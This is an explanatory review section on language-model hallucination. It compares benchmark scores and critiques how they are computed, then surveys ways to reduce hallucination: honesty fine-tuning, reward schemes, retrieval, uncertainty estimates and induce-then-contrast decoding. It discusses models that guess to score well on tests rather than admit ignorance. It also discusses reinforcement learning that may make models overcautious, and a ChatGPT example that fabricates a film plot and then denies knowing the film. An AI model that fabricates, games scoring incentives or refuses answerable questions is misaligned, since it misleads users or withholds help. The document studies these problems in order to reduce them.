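| Model | HaluEval (recognising) | SimpleQA (answering) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 38.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.0% | 24.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.5% | 28.9 |

The gap between the columns means little, because random guessing would score 50% on HaluEval's yes-or-no questions, while SimpleQA's questions were designed to be hard. The order of the models is more informative. GPT-4o leads on both tests, but the other two models swap places. Three models are too few to show whether the tests rank models differently, especially when their HaluEval scores are within 3.4 points of each other. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.1% on HaluEval, so the test may not separate strong models very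 well.

The survey gives F-score as the metric for SimpleQA, but its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the percentage of questions answered correctly in Wei and colleagues' results. As a result, the survey's table puts Claude ten points behind GPT-4o. Claude's F-score in those results was 35.0, close to GPT-4o's 38.4, because Claude skipped 35% of the questions and GPT-4o skipped 1%. Claude also hallucinated less on this test, giving wrong answers to 36.1% of the questions, compared with 60.8% for GPT-4o.

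Muru Zhang and colleagues' snowballing experiment gives more direct evidence that a model can recognise a falsehood and still write it.

Test results can also depend on the language used. Zhang and colleagues asked the July 2023 version of ChatGPT for the population of Denver in the 2020 census. In English it gave the correct figure, 715,522. When they asked in Chinese, it answered 73,921. When they asked in English but requested an answer in Chinese, it gave 704,621, an error that misreading a Chinese question can't explain. One question put to an old model doesn't show how common such failures are, but an English-only test would have missed both wrong answers.

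### Scores in late 2026

Models now answer far more SimpleQA questions correctly. SimpleQA Verified, by Haas and colleagues, keeps 1,000 of the original questions after removing ambiguous and repetitive ones (119 of the originals asked when Colombian municipalities were founded). Gemini 2.5 Pro led in September 2025 with 55.3% correct, and that December Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both scores are for models without search tools. Haas and colleagues found that performance is nearly perfect when models can search.

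Google DeepMind's broader FACTS tests also cover web search and images. For the questions that test memory, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires every answer to appear in Wikipedia, so the model has probably seen the fact in training. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%, in December 2025.

How often a model admits ignorance depends heavily on the prompt. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given no further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. The models it retested had declined an average of 15% of questions before the change, and declined under 1% after it. This makes it easier to compare what models know, but the scores no longer show which models would admit ignorance without that prompt.

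Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, instead told models to answer only if confident. Their test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human grading more closely than three other models did. The main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. Model A in the earlier example would score 0 and model B would score 36. In November 2025 the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

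In the October 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. This edition leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so models have probably improved more since 2025 than the scores show. Models score nearly the same on the published questions as on the private ones, so they are unlikely to have done well by memorising published answers.

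The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. Model A's rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, although only half of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. Combined with its score of 54, that implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score of 46 implies 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, about four times as many as Gemini 4 Carbon.

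A low hallucination rate isn't enough reason to recommend a model. The lowest rate on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

Developers' own figures can be harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra changed the model's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points between model versions and test runs, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card, OpenAI's technical account of the model, gives "barely any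 details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether Astra's 4.2% is better or worse than Gemini 4 Carbon's 11%.

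## How can hallucinations be reduced?

Zhang and colleagues group the remedies by the stage at which developers apply them, from pre-training to inference. Lamba and colleagues still used a similar grouping in 2026, though they call work on pre-training data "prevention" and use "mitigation" only for later stages.

### Cleaner training text

Developers rely on automatic filters because there is too much pre-training text to check by hand. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, learned from about two trillion tokens. GPT-3's developers favoured web pages that resembled a set of high-quality reference texts, and Llama 2's developers gave extra weight to factual sources such as Wikipedia, though Zhang and colleagues note that bots wrote some of its Swedish edition. Lee and colleagues (2022) instead put each document's title in front of its sentences, so that "She won the prize twice" appears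 with the winner's name. This improved results on TruthfulQA, the test built around common falsehoods.

Better data can remove errors that a model would otherwise copy. But it can't do much about errors on rare facts, since Kalai and colleagues showed that a model trained only on true text would still get many of these facts wrong.

### Training on "I don't know"

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for people to read. Zhang and colleagues list datasets with between 1,000 and 210,000 examples. When they looked through some widely used machine-written sets, such as the 52,000-example Alpaca, they found a considerable number of hallucinated answers.

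Even if those answers were corrected, true answers that the model never learned could still train it to answer without a basis. One remedy is to include examples in which the right response is "Sorry, I don't know", which Zhang and colleagues call **honesty-oriented SFT**. The developers of Moss, an open Chinese chatbot, published training data of this kind, and Meta's Llama team also used refusals in fine-tuning. Models trained this way learn to decline some questions.

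Zhang and colleagues have two objections to training a model on examples that answer "I don't know". They argue that the method generalises poorly, so a model that has learned to decline one kind of question may still invent answers to another. They also argue that the examples reflect the annotator's knowledge gaps, which may differ from the model's. If the model learned the answer in pre-training, the example teaches it to withhold that answer.

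They give no experimental result for the first objection. The second is a good argument against having people write the examples from their own knowledge, but developers can also test the model first. *BeHonest* (2024), a set of honesty tests, estimates what a model knows by sampling its answers repeatedly, then counts how often the model answers a known question correctly or declines an unknown one. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes other tests built around a particular model's knowledge. Repeated sampling can also produce training labels, as it did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with "I don't know" answers. These labels only fit the model that was sampled, so a developer would have to repeat the sampling for a new model.

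### Rewarding honest answers

Zhang and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning because the model produces its own answers and receives rewards according to whether they are right, so developers don't have to guess in advance which questions it can answer. Developers still need a reliable way to check the answers.

The survey's example is a reward scheme that John Schulman proposed in 2023. It distinguishes a confident answer ("It was 1912") from a hedged one ("I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure"). If the model has probability $p$ of being right, the average rewards are as follows.

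| Reply | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | +1 | −4 | $5p - 4$ |
| Hedged answer | +0.5 | −2 | $2.5p - 2$ |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A flat answer scores $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-4)$ on average. At $p = 0.8$, a flat answer, a hedged answer and "I don't know" all average zero. Above that, the flat answer scores highest, and below it "I don't know" does. For example, at 90% confidence a flat answer averages 0.5 and a hedged one 0.25. At 70% they average −0.5 and −0.25, both worse than the zero for abstaining.

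Hedging is never the best choice, because a hedged answer earns exactly half the reward of an unhedged one when right and half the penalty when wrong. If the expected score for answering is positive, an unhedged answer doubles it, and if it is negative, abstaining is better because it scores zero. A model that maximised this reward would therefore learn either to answer without hedging or to abstain, although Zhang and colleagues say the scheme is meant to encourage models to express uncertainty. A smaller penalty for hedged errors would fix this. If a hedged wrong answer lost 1 point instead of 2, hedging would be the best choice for any confidence between about 67% and 86%.

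Two years later, Kalai and colleagues proposed a similar rule for benchmarks. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and an error would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then has a positive average score when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. At $t = 0.8$ the penalty is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, the same as Schulman's penalty for a flat wrong answer. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its formula gives 3.)

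The main difference is that Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question. A single model can then do well on tests with different thresholds by adjusting how often it abstains, whereas hidden thresholds favour a cautious model on one test and a bold one on another. They also want these penalties in mainstream tests, including ones for software repair, because developers give more attention to those than to specialised hallucination tests.

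Stating the scoring rule isn't enough by itself. Four leading models scored below zero in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment, even though the prompt gave the penalties. A model also has to learn to act on its uncertainty. In the closest training experiment, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers. Rewarding abstention can create the same incentive as penalising errors. For example, take a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −4 for an error. Adding 4 to each score and dividing by 5 gives 1, 0.8 and 0, which rewards abstention and has no penalty for errors. The experiment therefore supports the general approach, but it doesn't show whether Schulman's particular numbers are a good choice.

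With those numbers, if a model has a 75% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the best policy is to decline them all, giving up about 75 right answers to avoid about 25 wrong ones. That much caution may be sensible for questions about drug doses but irritating for film trivia.

### The film that ChatGPT described and then denied

Zhang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can make a model too cautious. Their example is a conversation with the July 2023 version of ChatGPT about a film called *The Only Thing*, also known as *Four Flaming Days*. ChatGPT first introduced the film as a captivating drama about a young woman who returns to her hometown as it faces a disaster. When it was then asked for the genre, it replied that it knew of no film with either title. Zhang and colleagues take this as a refusal to give an answer the model already had, since its first reply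 had called the film a drama.

The plot in the first reply is made up, though the film is real. *The Only Thing* is a silent romance that Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer released on 22 November 1925. According to Silent Era, a reference site on early cinema, Elinor Glyn wrote it and its title was changed from *Four Flaming Days* before release. In Garza's synopsis, *Only Thing (1925)*, an English duke travels to the imaginary kingdom of Chekia and falls in love with Princess Thyra, who is bound to marry the kingdom's old, ill-tempered king. A revolution breaks out and the king is assassinated. There is no Emily or small town, and the "four days" could easily have come from the alternative title in the question.

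The conversation is therefore a fabrication followed by a refusal. "Drama" is correct, but it is a safe guess for almost any film, so it is weak evidence that the model knew anything about this one. The second reply may have been more honest. Over-caution is a risk when errors are heavily penalized, as the calculation with Schulman's rewards shows, but this example doesn't demonstrate it. The conversation better fits the survey's category of context-conflicting hallucination, because the second reply contradicts the first.

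### Looking things up

Most of the research Zhang and colleagues cover concerns methods used at inference, partly because these don't require retraining the model. The most familiar is retrieval, in which software fetches documents or search results for the model to use.

The simplest version fetches the documents before the model writes and adds them to the question. The alternative is to let the model write first and correct the draft afterwards. In a system called RARR, for example, a language model generates questions about its draft, a search engine looks for evidence, and the model edits the claims that the evidence doesn't support. Either way, the answer can draw on recent events or a company's private files, and a reader can trace a claim to its source.

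With retrieval, the accuracy of an answer depends partly on the sources. Web pages can be wrong, and some are written by language models. When a retrieved document conflicts with what the model learned in pre-training, the model sometimes follows its training instead. Models also use evidence less well when it is in the middle of a long text. An answer that misreports a correct document is still an input-conflicting hallucination.

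Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to make models rely more on retrieved text. Their method computes the probability of each next token twice, with the document and without it, and favours the tokens that the document makes more likely. If a model has learned that a company's chief executive is Smith and a new document names Jones, the comparison raises the probability of "Jones".

Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a made-up answer. Search also does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

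### Estimating uncertainty

A system that could identify doubtful claims could withhold them, check them or warn the user. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how doubtful a claim is.

The first method uses **token probabilities**. If the model gave a low probability to a name or date it generated, the claim is suspect. But users can't see these probabilities for many commercial models, and a low probability may only mean the answer could be phrased in several good ways.

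Another option is **stated confidence**, which means asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the scores tend to be too high.

The third method checks for **agreement between samples**. The software asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers match. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would fail this check. SelfCheckGPT, an early system, needs neither token probabilities nor outside documents. The hard part is deciding whether two differently worded answers agree. A later measure, semantic entropy, handles this by grouping answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups.

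Checking whether a model's answers agree catches only errors that vary from one answer to the next. A model that has firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so every time, so its answers will be as consistent as correct ones. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* tests how well different methods find these "stubborn" errors. For each question, the researchers sampled five answers from a Llama model, and they kept only the questions on which the answers largely agreed. They then measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

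The paper says that uncertainty measures "collapse" on this subset, but its figures show a smaller drop. Across two Llama models and three sets of questions, semantic entropy averaged 0.64 on the subset and 0.66 on the full sets. It was already a weak detector on the full sets, and the filter probably left some disagreement for it to measure.

The paper's own method averaged 0.73 on the subset. It adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question and measures how much this changes the gradient, the direction in which further training would adjust the model. The idea is that the noise changes the gradient less for well-supported facts than for memorised errors. The method requires full access to the model, and the researchers warn that it may also flag rare true facts, because a model may have memorised them in the same brittle way.

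### Subtracting a less truthful model

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023) followed up the survey with *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, which changes how a model picks each token. Their method, **Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD)**, makes a copy of the model worse at facts, then steers the original away from the tokens the copy tends to pick.

To build the copy, they had ChatGPT turn true statements into fluent false ones. For example, "ACL 2024 will be held in Bangkok" (ACL is a language-processing conference) might become "ACL 2024 will be held in Singapore". They then fine-tuned the model on these false statements, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from HaluEval in one experiment and 3,500 false biographies in another.

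ICD combines the two models' probabilities for each candidate token into a score,

$$F_t = \beta \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t};\, \theta) - \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t};\, \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $\theta$ stands for the original model's parameters and $\Delta\theta$ for the changes that fine-tuning made. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the original model. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, then gives the final distribution.

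Suppose the original model gives "Singapore" a probability of 45% and "Bangkok" 40%, while the less truthful copy gives them 80% and 10%. With $\beta = 1$, each token's weight is its original probability divided by the copy's. "Bangkok" gets 0.40/0.10 = 4 and "Singapore" gets 0.45/0.80 ≈ 0.56. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "Bangkok" rises to 88%.

The subtraction could also promote nonsense. A token to which the original model gives a probability of 0.1% and the copy 0.001% would get a weight of 100 and outrank both cities. ICD therefore discards any token whose original probability is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the most probable token's. This cutoff also protects grammar and common sense, which both models share and which the subtraction would otherwise penalise.

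The table gives TruthfulQA results for Llama 2 chat models. The test supplies possible answers and measures the probability the model gives each one. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best answer scores highest. MC2 measures how much probability goes to true answers, and MC3 compares each true answer with all the false ones.

| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, ordinary decoding | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
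| 70B model, ordinary decoding | 37.7 | 59.0 | 29.8 |
| 70B model contrasted with the 7B model | 33.7 | 60.0 | 33.1 |
| ICD, 7B model contrasted with itself under a misleading prompt | 37.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 |
| ICD, 7B model contrasted with its version before chat training | 41.8 | 60.4 | 34.4 |
| ICD, 7B model contrasted with a copy fine-tuned on falsehoods | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |

Fine-tuning on falsehoods was much more effective than using a misleading prompt. It also worked better than contrasting a large model with a small one, which suggests that a contrast model needs to be bad at facts specifically, not just weaker overall. General ability hardly changed, as the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46.4 to 46.0.

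The gain was smaller when the model had to write. On FActScore, the biography test, the share of supported facts rose from 63.8% to 66.3%. Zhang, Cui and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 70B model's 64.4%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The 70B model wrote biographies for 50.5% of the people, while the 7B model with ICD wrote them for only 36.1%, so the larger model may have attempted more obscure people.

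Later evidence gives some reason for caution about these methods. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested plain contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's predictions without first training that model on falsehoods. As Sun strengthened the contrast, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative ones fell from 76% to 42%, mostly because the model said less. Multiple-choice tests can't detect this problem because the model doesn't write its own answers.

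Sun did not test ICD, and the main comparison of methods used only 100 questions. Biographies written with ICD also contained slightly more facts than before (46.6 on average, up from 45.7), so they don't show the same trade-off. But the ICD experiments used models with much lower starting scores than current ones, and no result here shows that the gains carry over to current models. *DHI* (Guo et al., 2026) continues the approach with more varied induced errors and calls the weakened copy an "evil LLM".

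In Sun's tests, asking the model to reason before answering usually helped more than changing its token probabilities. Reasoning first raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's scores from 36.6% to 56.0% on HaluEval questions and from 75.6% to 81.2% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Having the model criticise and rewrite its answer raised scores by 12 points on 100 TruthfulQA questions, but by only 3.1 points on all 817.

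### What released systems use

Developers have reported using several of these methods. GPT-4's developers trained its reward model on artificial examples of hallucinations, and GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from about 30% to 60% with reinforcement learning. Llama 2's chat version came with a standing instruction not to share false information when it didn't know an answer.

These accounts date from 2023, and developers disclose much less about how they train the leading models of 2026. Users can still see that chatbots can search the web and that reasoning models work through a problem before answering, which builds in the step that helped in Sun's tests. Training for abstention is harder to see, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed widely in how often they declined SimpleQA Verified questions, which suggests that developers have not settled on one threshold for declining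 to answer.

Contrastive decoding is less practical for a large service. ICD, for example, has to run a second model for every token and needs access to the token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues don't name any released assistant that relies on it.
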